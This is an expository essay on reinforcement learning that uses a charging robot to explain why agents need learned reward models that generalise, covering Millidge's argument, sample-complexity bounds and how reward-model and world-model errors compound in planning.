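# From latent state to reward: why agents need reward models that generalise

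## The problem: from a state with many dimensions to one number

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent acts, its environment changes, and the agent receives some information about its new situation and a number, the reward, that rates that situation. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work that out from the rewards. Neuroscientists use the same scheme to describe how animals learn, with food and pain in place of the number.

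An agent often has to judge situations it has never been in, and for which it has therefore never received a reward. One remedy is to learn a function, called a *reward model*, that predicts the reward. A reward model is only useful if its predictions hold beyond the experience it was learned from.

### A robot in search of a charger

A small robot with a camera and a battery gauge roams an office building looking for charging docks. Its *reward*, the signal that measures how good the present moment is, equals 1 while current flows into the battery and 0 otherwise. An *observation* is what the robot's sensors deliver at one moment. Here it contains 12,289 numbers, three for each pixel of a 64 by 64 colour picture and one for the gauge reading.

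A single picture leaves a lot out, such as the dock behind the robot or the corridor it came through. So a neural network combines each observation with what came before into a *latent state*, a vector of, say, 512 numbers that represents the robot's situation. A second network, the *world model*, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. A latent state predicted by the world model rather than computed from an observation is an *imagined state*. A *rollout* is the sequence of imagined states that follows from a sequence of actions. The *planner* is the procedure that compares rollouts and picks the actions with the highest predicted return.

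Four parts of this picture are easy to confuse, partly because people loosely call several of them "reward". *W* is the set of possible states of the real world, *Z* is the set of possible latent states and *A* is the set of actions.

| | Type | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | *R*: *W* → number | The circuit that registers charging current |
| Reward model | *R̂*: *Z* → number | A learned prediction of what that circuit would register |
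| Value function | *V*: *Z* → number | A learned estimate of all the charging still to come |
| Policy | *π*: *Z* → probabilities over *A* | The rule that picks the next action |

(Reward can also depend on the action. Leaving that out changes nothing here.)

The *true reward* and the reward model have different inputs. The charging circuit responds to a current in a wire and cannot take 512 numbers as input. The environment, the body or a human judge supplies the true reward, and the agent sees only the results.

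The reward model and the value function take the same input and differ in what they predict. *Value* is the expected sum of rewards from a state onwards, with later ones discounted:

*V*(*z*₀) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

where *γ* is a number a little below 1. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the robot stands three steps from a dock that will give it a single reward of 1. The reward where it stands is 0, but the value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. Value also depends on the policy. If the robot's habit is to turn round just before the dock, the value of that spot is 0, while the correct output of the reward model is the same whatever the robot's habits are.

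### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, gave a compact case for why an agent needs a reward model, on the way to a claim about why animals respond to each other's pain. He had the brain in mind. On his account the cortex builds a world model from the senses, older structures beneath it hand out reward, and between the two lies a "fearsome translation problem". Together with an earlier essay of his, the argument comes to this:

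1. The latent state has many dimensions, and the agent learns it by modelling its sensory input, not by predicting reward.
2. Reward has few dimensions, perhaps only one.
3. The agent will never experience the reward of most latent states.
4. The agent needs reward estimates for some of those states anyway.
5. No built-in function can score an arbitrary state. Millidge's name for such a function, if an agent had one, is a *utility oracle*. ("Utility" is the decision theorist's word for how much an agent wants an outcome, and he uses it interchangeably with reward.)

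So the agent must learn a function from latent state to reward, and the function must work for states it has not met.

Premise 3 is the easiest to accept. If each of the robot's 512 numbers could only be high or low, there would be 2⁵¹² latent states, or about 10¹⁵⁴. A robot that passes through ten states a second sees about 300 million in a year. Most of the possible states correspond to no situation the robot could be in, so the count overstates the support for the premise. But the robot will hardly ever get exactly the same picture with the same recent past, so nearly every state it meets is still new to it.

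The robot learns *R̂* by supervised learning, that is, from examples that come with the right answer. It stores pairs (*zᵢ*, *rᵢ*) of a latent state and the reward that arrived with it, then adjusts the parameters of *R̂* to reduce the squared error Σ(*R̂*(*zᵢ*) − *rᵢ*)². Often *R̂* is a small network on top of a larger one, and people then call it a *reward head*.

A list of the stored pairs would have no error on this measure, but it would be useless as soon as the robot reached a state not on the list. The robot needs *generalisation*, which is accurate prediction on states outside the training data. The corresponding failure is *misgeneralisation*, in which the model confidently extends a learned pattern to states where it is false. For example, a robot that has only charged at white boxes on grey walls may predict that a radiator will charge it. The risk grows when a state is *out of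 distribution*, meaning unlike the training data, as when somebody carries the robot into the garden.

Millidge lists three uses for the learned function. The simplest is to predict reward from the current state. The second is to learn values. A standard method moves *V*(*z*) a little towards *R̂*(*z*) + *γV*(*z′*), where *z′* is the state that follows *z*. If the robot was actually in *z*, it can use the reward it received in place of *R̂*(*z*), but if it only imagined *z*, it received no reward and needs *R̂*(*z*).

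Planning is where the need is most acute. The planner scores a rollout of *H* steps with

*R̂*(*z*₀) + *γR̂*(*z*₁) + … + *γ*ᴴ⁻¹*R̂*(*z*ᴴ⁻¹) + *γ*ᴴ*V*(*z*ᴴ).

Say the robot knows a dock eight steps to the right, worth 0.9⁸ or 0.43. To the left is an office it has never entered, where the world model predicts something dock-like three steps in. If *R̂* gives that imagined state 0.7, the left-hand rollout scores 0.51 and the robot goes left. If *R̂* gives it 0.5, the score is 0.36 and the robot goes right. The whole decision turns on one output of the reward model, for a state in which no current has ever flowed. (A planner that hunts for high predictions will also tend to find the mistaken ones, which is a problem in its own right.)

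### Could somebody just write the function?

Premise 5 is the one engineers will dispute, because they write reward functions all the time. Millidge replies with a thought experiment about a standard example in AI safety, a machine whose only aim is to fill the reachable universe with paperclips. The output of its reward function is simply a count of paperclips, but Millidge asks what the function should take as its input.

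If the reward function takes observations as input, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the machine's sensors, which they probably don't. The machine also gets reward only for paperclips in view, so it does best to keep watching the ones it has, and it loses reward whenever it looks away to make more. If it adds a sensor or switches one off for repair, the function no longer fits the observations.

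Suppose instead that the function reads the machine's internal state. That solves the staring problem, since the internal state can keep track of paperclips out of sight. But the machine learns its internal state, and when it learns a better way to represent the world, the numbers the old function reads change their meaning. Even if the representation eventually stopped changing, the designers would have had to understand it before it existed to write the function. They could write the function in human concepts and let the machine learn the mapping from its own states to those concepts, but Millidge points out that this is again a learned reward model, with an extra step.

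The complaint about staring applies only to a function of the *current* observation, and theorists often use a function of the whole record instead. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011), for example, defines a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an entire history of actions and observations. Such a function could count a paperclip that the agent saw earlier but no longer sees. But its designer would have to specify how to infer the contents of the world from years of camera footage, which is the job of a world model and at least as hard as the original task.

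The charging robot is a better test because its hand-written rule is trivial. The reward is 1 if the charging current is above zero. The world model could predict the current, and the rule could then be applied to that prediction. Designers of planning agents commonly do something similar by decoding imagined states back into observations and running the known reward function on those. But this requires a learned network to predict, from a latent state that never occurred, whether current would flow, so the network does the same job as a reward model and has to generalise just as far.

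Chess and Go are exceptions that need no reward model. The rules are fixed, there is a standard way to represent a position, and a few lines of code can check who has won, in an imagined game as well as a real one. But a program usually cannot search to the end of the game, so even with the true reward available, it has to estimate the value of positions in the middle. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, used a formula that its makers had written by hand from piece counts and positional rules of thumb. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a learned value function.

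Millidge acknowledges that he cannot prove it is impossible to write the function by hand. His paperclip example suggests that this would be very hard for goals that concern the wider world, but it gives little reason to think so for goals that a sensor or a rulebook can check.

### No questions about what might have been

A narrower version of premise 5 is easier to defend. In this version, the agent can only observe its true reward function in operation and cannot query it about hypothetical situations. Steven Byrnes includes this condition in his definition of a model-based agent in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He gives the example of a person who expects not to enjoy a film the second time but, on watching it, likes it even more. Under his definition, the agent also learns a predictive model of itself and its world, learns to predict its immediate and longer-term rewards,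 and takes the actions that those models predict will lead to high reward.

This argument allows the true reward function to be entirely built in. Evolution gave infants pain nerves, and the robot's makers gave it a charging circuit, but neither responds to a fall or a dock that the agent is only imagining. The argument requires only that the agent has no access to a good reward function that accepts imagined states, not that nobody could write one. Animals and most robots lack such access, but a program that plans inside a simulator has it if it can call the simulator's reward code.

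Byrnes's agent has a reward model and a value function, and he explains why it needs both, referring to MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to plan in board games and video games. Suppose that in a rollout the robot reaches a dock, collects its one reward of 1, and rolls away with nothing further to gain. The value drops from 1 to 0 between two steps. From the value function alone, the robot cannot tell whether its estimates are inconsistent or whether that step brought a reward. With a reward model that returns 1 at the dock, the estimates are consistent: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

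### AIXI is a poor example of a utility oracle

Millidge's standard example of an agent with a fixed utility function is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A reader of Millidge's earlier essay objected that AIXI does not have a fixed utility function, and the literature supports the objection.

In Hutter's framework, AIXI receives reward as part of its perceptions (*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, 2018) and does not know its environment. It considers every program that could be generating those perceptions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. AIXI discards programs once they contradict the history so far (Hutter, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2012), and it chooses its actions by the reward that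 the remaining programs lead it to expect.

With AIXI controlling the charging robot, one program in its collection gives reward whenever current flows. Another does the same except on the fifth floor, where the robot has never been. Both fit the record perfectly. If the exception takes 20 more bits to write, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so AIXI will expect reward at fifth-floor docks. AIXI thus generalises from experienced rewards to new states through its preference for short programs, whereas a neural network does so through its smoothness.

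The agent Millidge describes does exist in theory, as a variant of AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to utility functions other than the sum of rewards, so its environments can produce only observations. However, the utility function must be continuous for an optimal policy to exist. For example, suppose an agent gets its only payoff the first time it presses a button, and the payoff at step *t* is 1 − 1/*t*. The agent should press eventually, but at every step it would do better to wait one more, so no policy is optimal.

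The correction invalidates an illustration Millidge uses but otherwise supports his argument. Even an agent with unlimited computation has to infer future rewards from past ones if it receives reward through a channel.

### What an agent without a planner needs

If an agent must act on the reward of states it has not visited, and it cannot look that reward up, then some learned function inside it has to generalise from the states it did visit. This argument does not show that the function will generalise well, how much experience it would need to do so, or that it has to be a separate reward model.

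An agent can plan without a reward model that generalises. Dyna-Q, a simple textbook algorithm, stores its world model and rewards in a table and plans by replaying entries from it. It replays only actions it has already tried, so it never needs a reward that the table lacks. In a maze of 47 states, an agent that replayed 50 steps for each real one found a near-optimal route in about three attempts, against about 25 without replay. A table would be of little use to an office robot, because almost every entry would describe a state the robot never sees again.

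Many agents do not plan. They adjust a value function or a policy directly each time a real reward arrives, and because they never imagine a state, they never have to score one. A commenter on Millidge's essay thought that much of what he attributes to reward models really belongs to learned value functions, because a prediction of immediate reward is one more fact in the agent's picture of the world and need not steer its behaviour. The commenter is right about agents that do not plan. But a robot of this kind still has to choose which way to turn in a corridor it has never seen, so its value function or policy must return something sensible for a latent state that was not in the training data. Generalising is no easier for these agents, even though the value function or policy has to do it instead of a reward model.

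It may even be heavier. A value function combines what is rewarding, how the building is laid out and how the robot tends to behave. If somebody locks a door on the way to the dock, the values along that corridor become wrong, and a robot with only a value function must unlearn them by bumping into the door. The reward model is still correct, because docks still charge batteries, and a robot that has one can correct its world model and plan another route.

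## Theory: how many rewarded states a reward model needs

Learning a reward model is a form of *regression*, which means estimating a function from a limited number of noisy examples. Statisticians have worked out how fast the error can shrink as the number of examples grows. Their formulas imply that the charging robot needs anywhere from a few hours to millions of years of experience, depending on what we assume about the reward function.

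### Counting the states

A fairer count than the earlier 2⁵¹² assumes that only 20 of the robot's 512 numbers vary freely and that knowing each to one part in ten is enough. That still leaves 10²⁰ cells. An agent that visited ten new cells a second for 80 years without pause would reach about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ of them, or one in four billion. If only three numbers varied freely, there would be 1,000 cells, and the same agent could visit them all in under two minutes.

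An agent cannot infer the rewards of unvisited cells from its data alone. Suppose the reward in each cell is either 0 or 1, and *k* cells remain unvisited. There are 2ᵏ ways to assign their rewards, all consistent with the data, and exactly half put a 1 in whichever new cell the agent enters next. If all are equally likely, no learning algorithm, including a neural network, can predict that cell's reward better than a coin toss. This is the *no-free-lunch* argument. A prediction about an unvisited state therefore always depends on an assumption about the reward function as well as on the data. (AIXI's assumption was that shorter programs are more likely.) Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, likewise note that statisticians need structural assumptions to derive any non-trivial error rate.

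A reward function can be complicated even though its output is a single number. A six-digit combination lock has an output of one bit, open or shut, yet somebody who has tried half a million combinations without success knows only that the right one is among the rest. Similarly, an arbitrary reward of 0 or 1 on 10²⁰ cells takes 10²⁰ bits to write down. The agent has only one reward function to learn, compared with 512 functions for the world model, but that one function can be as complicated as any of the others.

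### If the reward is smooth

The mildest useful assumption is that similar states have similar rewards. Let *n* be the number of states whose reward the agent has received, *d* the number of dimensions of the state, and *s* the smoothness of the reward function, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. With *s* = 1, the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. The squared error of the best possible method then falls in proportion to

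*n*^(−2*s*/(2*s* + *d*)).

Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that this rate is optimal. He stated the rate for the error before squaring, so his exponent is half as large.

For *s* = 1, a rough argument gives the same formula. The agent could divide the space into cells of width *h* and predict the average of the rewards received in each cell. The true reward varies by about *h* within a cell, which contributes a squared error of about *h*². Averaging reduces the squared error from noise to the same level with about 1/*h*² rewards per cell. There are 1/*h*ᵈ cells, so the agent needs *n* = 1/*h*^(*d* + 2) rewards in all, and the squared error *h*² equals *n*^(−2/(2 + *d*)).

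Cutting the error tenfold takes about 316 times the data in three dimensions, where the exponent is −2/5, and 10¹¹ times the data in 20 dimensions, where the exponent is −1/11.

A much smoother function would take far less data to learn. With *s* = 10 in 20 dimensions, the exponent is −1/2, and cutting the error tenfold takes only a hundred times the data. But few people would claim that a real reward is that smooth. The robot's reward doesn't even satisfy *s* = 1, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the contacts touch. Nagler and Langer conclude that smoothness alone cannot explain why neural networks do well on high-dimensional inputs.

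### If the states have fewer dimensions than numbers

In an empty building with constant lighting, the robot's picture depends only on where it stands (two numbers) and which way it faces (one number). The battery gauge adds a fourth number, so the possible observations lie on a four-dimensional surface in a 12,289-dimensional space.

One way to measure this is the *Minkowski dimension*, which is based on how many boxes are needed to cover the set of possible states. The set has dimension *d* if, as the boxes get very small, halving their width multiplies the number needed by 2ᵈ. This smaller *d* goes in the exponent of the error rate.

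The learner does not need to know the surface in advance. *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds* (2007) showed that a standard method, which fits a small polynomial around each point of interest, reaches the lower-dimensional rate without estimating the surface. *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) proved a similar result for a simpler method, which averages the rewards of the most similar recorded states. That method's rate depends on the dimension near the state whose reward is being predicted, so a robot could predict well in an empty corridor but badly in a lobby, where each person walking about adds dimensions. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) extended the result to neural networks, and to sets too irregular to count as smooth surfaces.

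The reward function can also have a simple structure of its own. It may depend on only three directions in the latent space, or it may work in stages, with one stage locating the dock relative to the robot and the next determining from that position whether the contacts touch. Nagler and Langer prove that for functions built in stages, the hardest single stage determines how fast the error falls as rewarded states are added. A function of 20 numbers whose stages each take three inputs can therefore need about as few rewarded states as a function of three numbers. Their result also allows for disturbances that push states slightly off the surface, since the low dimension still holds at any resolution coarser than the disturbance.

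These theorems guarantee less than they appear to, because they describe how fast the error falls but leave out a constant factor. Nagler and Langer warn that the constants typically grow exponentially with dimension. The rates are also for the network that fits the data best, which ordinary training may not find.

### If the reward is linear in known features

A much stronger assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of features the agent already has:

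*R̂*(*z*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*z*) + … + *w*_d *φ*_d(*z*)

Each *φ* is a known function of the latent state, so the agent only has to learn the *d* weights. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the data. With *n* rewards, its error beyond the unpredictable noise is about *σ*²*d*/*n*, where *σ*² is the noise variance. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that no method can guarantee less than *σ*²*d*/(*n* − *d* + 1), however the features are distributed. With 512 features and 51,200 rewards, both formulas give about 0.01 of the noise variance. The robot would collect that many rewards in 85 minutes, but the formulas assume independent samples, and successive moments in a robot's life are far from independent.

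Under all three assumptions, the robot can start from the error it has after one hour and ask how long it would take to cut that error tenfold:

| Assumption | Squared error falls as | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth (*s* = 1), 20 dimensions | *n*^(−1/11) | 11 million years |
| Smooth (*s* = 1), 3 dimensions | *n*^(−2/5) | 13 days |
| Linear in known features | 1/*n* | 10 hours |

If the true reward is not linear in the features, the model approaches the best linear approximation, and more data does not close the remaining gap. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the number of features may be a poor measure of a problem's complexity, because learning can stay efficient even with a very large set of features if the world's transitions are regular enough.

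The linear case also shows precisely how one kind of misgeneralisation arises. Suppose one feature stands for "white box" and another for "metal contacts", and every dock the robot has used had both. The data then determine that the two weights sum to 1, but not how much each contributes. As Mourtada points out, no amount of such data can determine a weight along a direction in which the data never vary, and this matters once a new state varies in that direction. A common solution is to choose the smallest weights, which here are 0.5 each. The robot will then predict a reward of 0.5 for a white radiator, however many times it has charged successfully.

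### What the features have to preserve

The regression method hardly matters in these comparisons. The representation matters much more, since good features can make a hopeless regression easy. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) makes this point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its designers gave it the board as an 8 by 8 array of pieces. A robot at a real chessboard gets a colour image, which changes with the lighting, the viewing angle and the style of the pieces even when the position stays the same. Konidaris also describes a robot in a square room that earns +10 in one corner and −1 for hitting a wall. An algorithm compressed the robot's camera images into a low-dimensional map of the room, on which the reward is a simple function of location.

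An agent can learn such features before it receives any reward, and reward models for text take theirs from a language model. But features learned for another purpose may be poorly suited to predicting the reward.

Latent states may leave out something the reward depends on. Suppose each dock has a small light that shows whether it is live, and the latent state doesn't record the light. The reward model then gets the same input for live and dead docks. If they are equally common, its best prediction is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25, however many docks the robot tries. This can easily happen when a network learns its latent state by reconstructing images. The light covers perhaps four pixels out of 4,096, so leaving it out adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, whereas leaving out the carpet's pattern adds a lot. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial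 Observability* (2026) warns that reconstruction can bias the latent state towards visual detail that is irrelevant to control.

Or the latent state may record the light so faintly that live and dead docks end up close together, and the reward changes steeply between them. If it changes *L* times as fast per unit of distance, the cells in the earlier argument have to be *L* times narrower, and the agent needs *L*ᵈ times as many rewards. Doubling the steepness multiplies that number by 8 in three dimensions and by about a million in 20. A linear model avoids this problem by giving the faint feature a large weight. But when it scores an imagined state, that weight also multiplies any error in the world model's prediction of the feature.

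### Good features for value can still leave learning expensive

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses a binary tree to prove that good features don't always make reinforcement learning sample-efficient. The agent starts at the root and turns left or right until it reaches a leaf. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. A tree with 30 levels has about 540 million leaves.

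Each state in the tree gets a random vector of features. In a space of many dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular. So if the agent used the features of the right state as its weights, the weighted sum would be close to 1 for that state and close to 0 for every other state on the same level. A linear function of the features can therefore predict value with only a small error. But the agent doesn't know those weights, and finding no reward at one leaf gives it almost no information about the others. It has to search the leaves more or less one by one, even if it knows everything about the tree except the reward.

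The small error in the features matters a lot. In a world without randomness, an agent whose features represent the best achievable values *exactly* can learn efficiently. But *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) showed that exact features are not enough in general. In its construction, rewards are random, there are very many actions, and a planner can query a simulator about any state. The planner still needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with either the number of features or the number of steps.

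Their example relies on a tiny difference in value between the best action and the next best. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, therefore required a clear difference in every state. An agent that can jump to any state in a simulator then needs few samples, but one that must reach states by acting can still need exponentially many. In Wang, Wang and Kakade's example, each step has at least a one-in-two chance of ending the episode, so nearly every route ends early.

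Computing time can also be an obstacle. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume that value is exactly linear for every policy in some set and consider the problem of finding a policy nearly as good as the best in that set. They prove that this is NP-hard for one natural choice of the set, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP.

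These are all worst cases, and nobody has shown that an office building resembles them. But they rule out a general theorem that good features for value are enough.

### Why immediate reward is easier to predict

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, compared the two tasks under the same assumptions. Their agent learns from stored data that vary as evenly as possible across all *d* features, and the value of every policy is exactly linear in those features. If an episode lasts one step, value equals immediate reward, and least squares estimates it well from a moderate amount of data. If an episode lasts *H* steps, every method needs on the order of (*d*/2)ᴴ samples to get even a rough estimate of a policy's value. For 20 features and ten steps, that is about ten billion samples. Their example has two actions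 and a number of states roughly proportional to *d* times *H*, so the difficulty does not come from a large state space.

The difference comes from the training examples. The agent receives a reward with each state it visits, so it has the correct reward, plus noise, for each of those states. The agent never observes a state's value and must estimate it from later rewards or value estimates, so errors can multiply at every step back from the end.

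A linear reward model also suits an agent that plans, because it can be accurate on imagined states unlike anything in the training data. If the data vary enough along every feature direction and the reward really is linear everywhere, the model is accurate on *any* distribution of states. A robot that had also seen white boxes without contacts would predict the white radiator's reward correctly.

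A reward model can be accurate on almost every state and still be useless for planning, which is why the binary tree is not a counterexample. Its immediate reward is also nearly linear in the features, yet the agent cannot find it. A model that predicts 0 everywhere is wrong about only one leaf in 540 million, but planning depends on that leaf. Du and colleagues suggest that the agent's real difficulty is not knowing on which states its reward predictions need to be accurate. Immediate reward is therefore easier to predict on states like those in the data, or wherever the linear assumption holds, but a rare reward that the agent has never found remains as hard to find as the combination of a lock.

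### When the agent has to learn the features too

The lower bounds for linear values assume that the agent already has its features, but a real agent usually has to learn them. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics*, studied how much harder this makes the problem. In their worst case, the world consists of *N* binary trees with *N* leaves each. The agent starts in a random tree and earns a reward only at the leaf whose number matches the tree's. It knows these rules, but the tree number it observes is shifted by a fixed amount that it doesn't know. An unrewarded attempt rules out only one possible shift, so the agent needs on the order of *N*/log *N* episodes, or roughly 70,000 for a million possible shifts. If somebody labelled its observations with the true states, on the order of log *N* examples, about 14 in this case, could be enough.

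Many well-studied problems that are tractable when the agent sees the latent state become intractable in this way. Assumptions about values help least, because the agent needs a good representation to use them, and they are too weak to help it learn one. Problems that rely on assumptions about the world's transitions sometimes remain tractable, as do contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the agent sees a situation, picks an action and immediately receives its reward.

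Some agents use the reward to shape the latent state. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) proves that two methods that learn their latent state by predicting costs (negative rewards) find good controls from a finite number of samples. The proof covers a simple class of worlds, with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a cost that is quadratic in the state. But a cost such as the squared distance to a target stays the same when the whole latent space rotates around the target, so predicting costs leaves the coordinates partly undetermined. Predicting one step ahead may not fix them consistently, so the paper suggests training the model to predict several steps ahead.

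These results favour an agent that learns a reward model and a world model over one that relies on good features for value alone. Weisz and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that learning becomes tractable again when the reward is linear in known features and the transitions have a matching low-dimensional structure. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) shows that if the reward and the next latent state are both approximately linear in the current latent state, the errors in these two predictions together bound the error in value.

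## Theory: how errors in predicted reward reach values and plans

A planner adds up predicted rewards, so errors in the reward model add up too. The total error depends mostly on how far ahead the agent looks and how many plans it compares.

### The Bellman equation

In the definition of value, E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …], every term after the first contains a factor *γ*. Taking that factor out leaves *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + …, whose expectation is the value of the next state. So the value of a state is the reward there plus *γ* times the expected value of the state that follows:

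*V*(*z*) = *R*(*z*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*z′* | *z*) *V*(*z′*)

This is the *Bellman equation*. *R*(*z*) is the average true reward in latent state *z*, and *P*(*z′* | *z*) is the probability that *z′* comes next under the agent's policy. The sum runs over all possible next states. This form assumes that the latent state includes everything that affects the future. With *γ* = 0.9, the robot three steps from a dock has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, as before.

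Because the agent has no access to *R* or *P*, it solves the same equation with its reward model *R̂* and the world model's probabilities *P̂*, which gives an estimate *V̂*.

### The simulation lemma

Let *ε*_R be the largest error of the reward model at any state. Let *ε*_P be the largest error of the world model, measured as *total variation*, which is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a door is open 70% of the time and the model predicts 69.9%, the total variation is 0.001. Subtracting the agent's Bellman equation from the true one gives

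*V* − *V̂* = (*R* − *R̂*) + *γ* Σ (*P* − *P̂*)*V* + *γ* Σ *P̂*(*V* − *V̂*).

The reward difference is at most *ε*_R. The difference in probabilities contributes at most *γε*_P*V*_max, where *V*_max is the largest possible value, because the worst the world model can do is move a share *ε*_P of the probability between a state worth *V*_max and a state worth nothing. What remains is the value error one step later, multiplied by *γ*. If Δ is the largest value error at any state, then Δ ≤ *ε*_R + *γε*_P*V*_max + *γ*Δ, and therefore

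Δ ≤ (*ε*_R + *γε*_P*V*_max) / (1 − *γ*).

This result is the *simulation lemma*. Many papers measure the transition error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation, and then halve that sum in the formula. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) does this.

With a discount of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100. If the reward error is 0.01 and the transition error is 0.001, the reward part of the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1.0, and the transition part is 0.99 × 0.001 × 100/0.01 = 9.9. The transition error is ten times smaller but adds about ten times as much to the bound, because 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the value, enters the reward part once and the transition part twice, the second time through *V*_max.

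*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe compared with model error. This is right for errors of equal size, but *ε*_R is the largest error at *any* state, including states the agent has never visited. If a reward model is perfect except at one white radiator, which it scores as 1, then *ε*_R = 1 and the bound is 100, which excludes no possible error in value.

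The lemma is also looser than it has to be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof adds a fresh *ε*_P of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead follow the share of the probability on which the true and predicted futures still agree. After *t* steps this share is at least (1 − *ε*_P)ᵗ. For rewards between 0 and 1 they obtain

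Δ ≤ 1/(1 − *γ*) − (1 − *ε*_R) / (1 − *γ*(1 − *ε*_P)).

With the numbers above, this gives a total of 9.9 instead of 10.9. The gain is larger for worse models. With a transition error of 0.01, the usual formula gives 100, which is uninformative, and the new one gives about 50.

This bound can't be tightened without further assumptions, because one case reaches it exactly. In that case, the robot is on a working dock where it can stay for ever, so the true value is 100. Its reward model predicts 0.99 per step instead of 1, and its world model predicts a 0.001 chance at each step that the dock permanently stops working. The predicted value is therefore 90.1.

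An error in value matters only if it changes what the agent does. *Regret* is the return an agent loses by acting on what it has learned instead of on the truth. Lobel and Parr give the general rule that regret is at most twice the value error. For example, if every policy's predicted value is wrong by at most 9.9, a planner may underestimate the best policy by 9.9 and overestimate a poor one by 9.9. Picking the policy with the highest predicted value can therefore lose up to 19.8.

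### Imagined states drift

The simulation lemma has separate terms for errors in the reward model and the world model, but in a rollout the world model's errors can cause errors in predicted reward. The reward model gets its input from the world model, and that input moves further from the truth with every imagined step. Even a reward model that is accurate at every state the robot would actually reach can be wrong at the states the world model predicts instead.

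*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) works this out for a fixed sequence of actions. Let *ε*_F be the largest distance between the predicted and true next latent states after one step. The paper makes two *Lipschitz* assumptions, which limit how fast a function can change. If two latent states are a distance *D* apart, the reward model's outputs for them differ by at most *L*_R*D*, and the world model's next states are at most *L*_F*D* apart.

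The distance *e*ₖ between the imagined and the true state after *k* steps then obeys

*e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L*_F*e*ₖ + *ε*_F,

because the model passes on the old error, multiplied by at most *L*_F, and adds a new one. The predicted reward at step *k* is wrong by at most *L*_R*e*ₖ + *ε*_R.

In the simplest case *L*_F = 1 and there is no discount. Say the world model misplaces the robot by one millimetre per step, and the predicted reward changes by at most 1 per metre. After *k* steps the robot's imagined position is up to *k* millimetres off, so the reward errors due to drift are 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. Over *H* steps they add up to *L*_R*ε*_F*H*(*H* − 1)/2, which grows with the square of the horizon. The reward model's own error adds only *ε*_R*H*. With *ε*_R = 0.01 the two parts are:

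| Steps in the rollout | Reward model's own error | Error from drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 499.5 |

Drift overtakes the reward model's own error at about 21 steps. The 2022 survey gives this kind of quadratic growth as the reason some agents limit rollouts to fewer than ten steps.

The drift depends heavily on *L*_F. If *L*_F is 0.9, each step shrinks the old error and the drift never exceeds one centimetre. If it is 1.1, the drift can pass a metre within 50 steps. The steepness of the reward model matters just as much. The robot is either charging or not, so a good reward model might have to go from 0 to 1 within a centimetre. That makes *L*_R a hundred times larger, which also multiplies the values in the drift column by a hundred, up to the largest possible prediction error.

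These are worst cases, and errors were milder in Song and Cai's own experiments, which tested six kinds of world model on simulated networks of 50 linked nodes. Five had a lower median error after 48 steps than after one, while the median error of the sixth, a plain graph convolutional network, rose from 0.58 to 0.99. When Song and Cai disturbed a rollout slightly, the disturbance died away, as expected when *L*_F is below 1. Experiments are needed to measure how far real reward heads go wrong on imagined states.

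One can also avoid the Lipschitz assumptions by training the world model and the reward model together to predict the rewards along whole rollouts, as Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues (2019) do in *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction*. The latent state may then drift, provided the predicted rewards are accurate. If the average squared error of those rewards is at most *ε*² on every rollout of *H* steps, the predicted return is wrong by at most *εH*, and the planner loses at most 2*εH*. (Havens and colleagues state this with √*H* in place of *H*, but that requires *ε*² to limit the sum of the squared errors, whereas they define the loss as an average.) With *ε* = 0.01 and their planning horizon of 12 steps, the planner loses at most 0.24. It is hard to keep the error small on *every* rollout, because the planner will consider many that resemble nothing in the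 training data.

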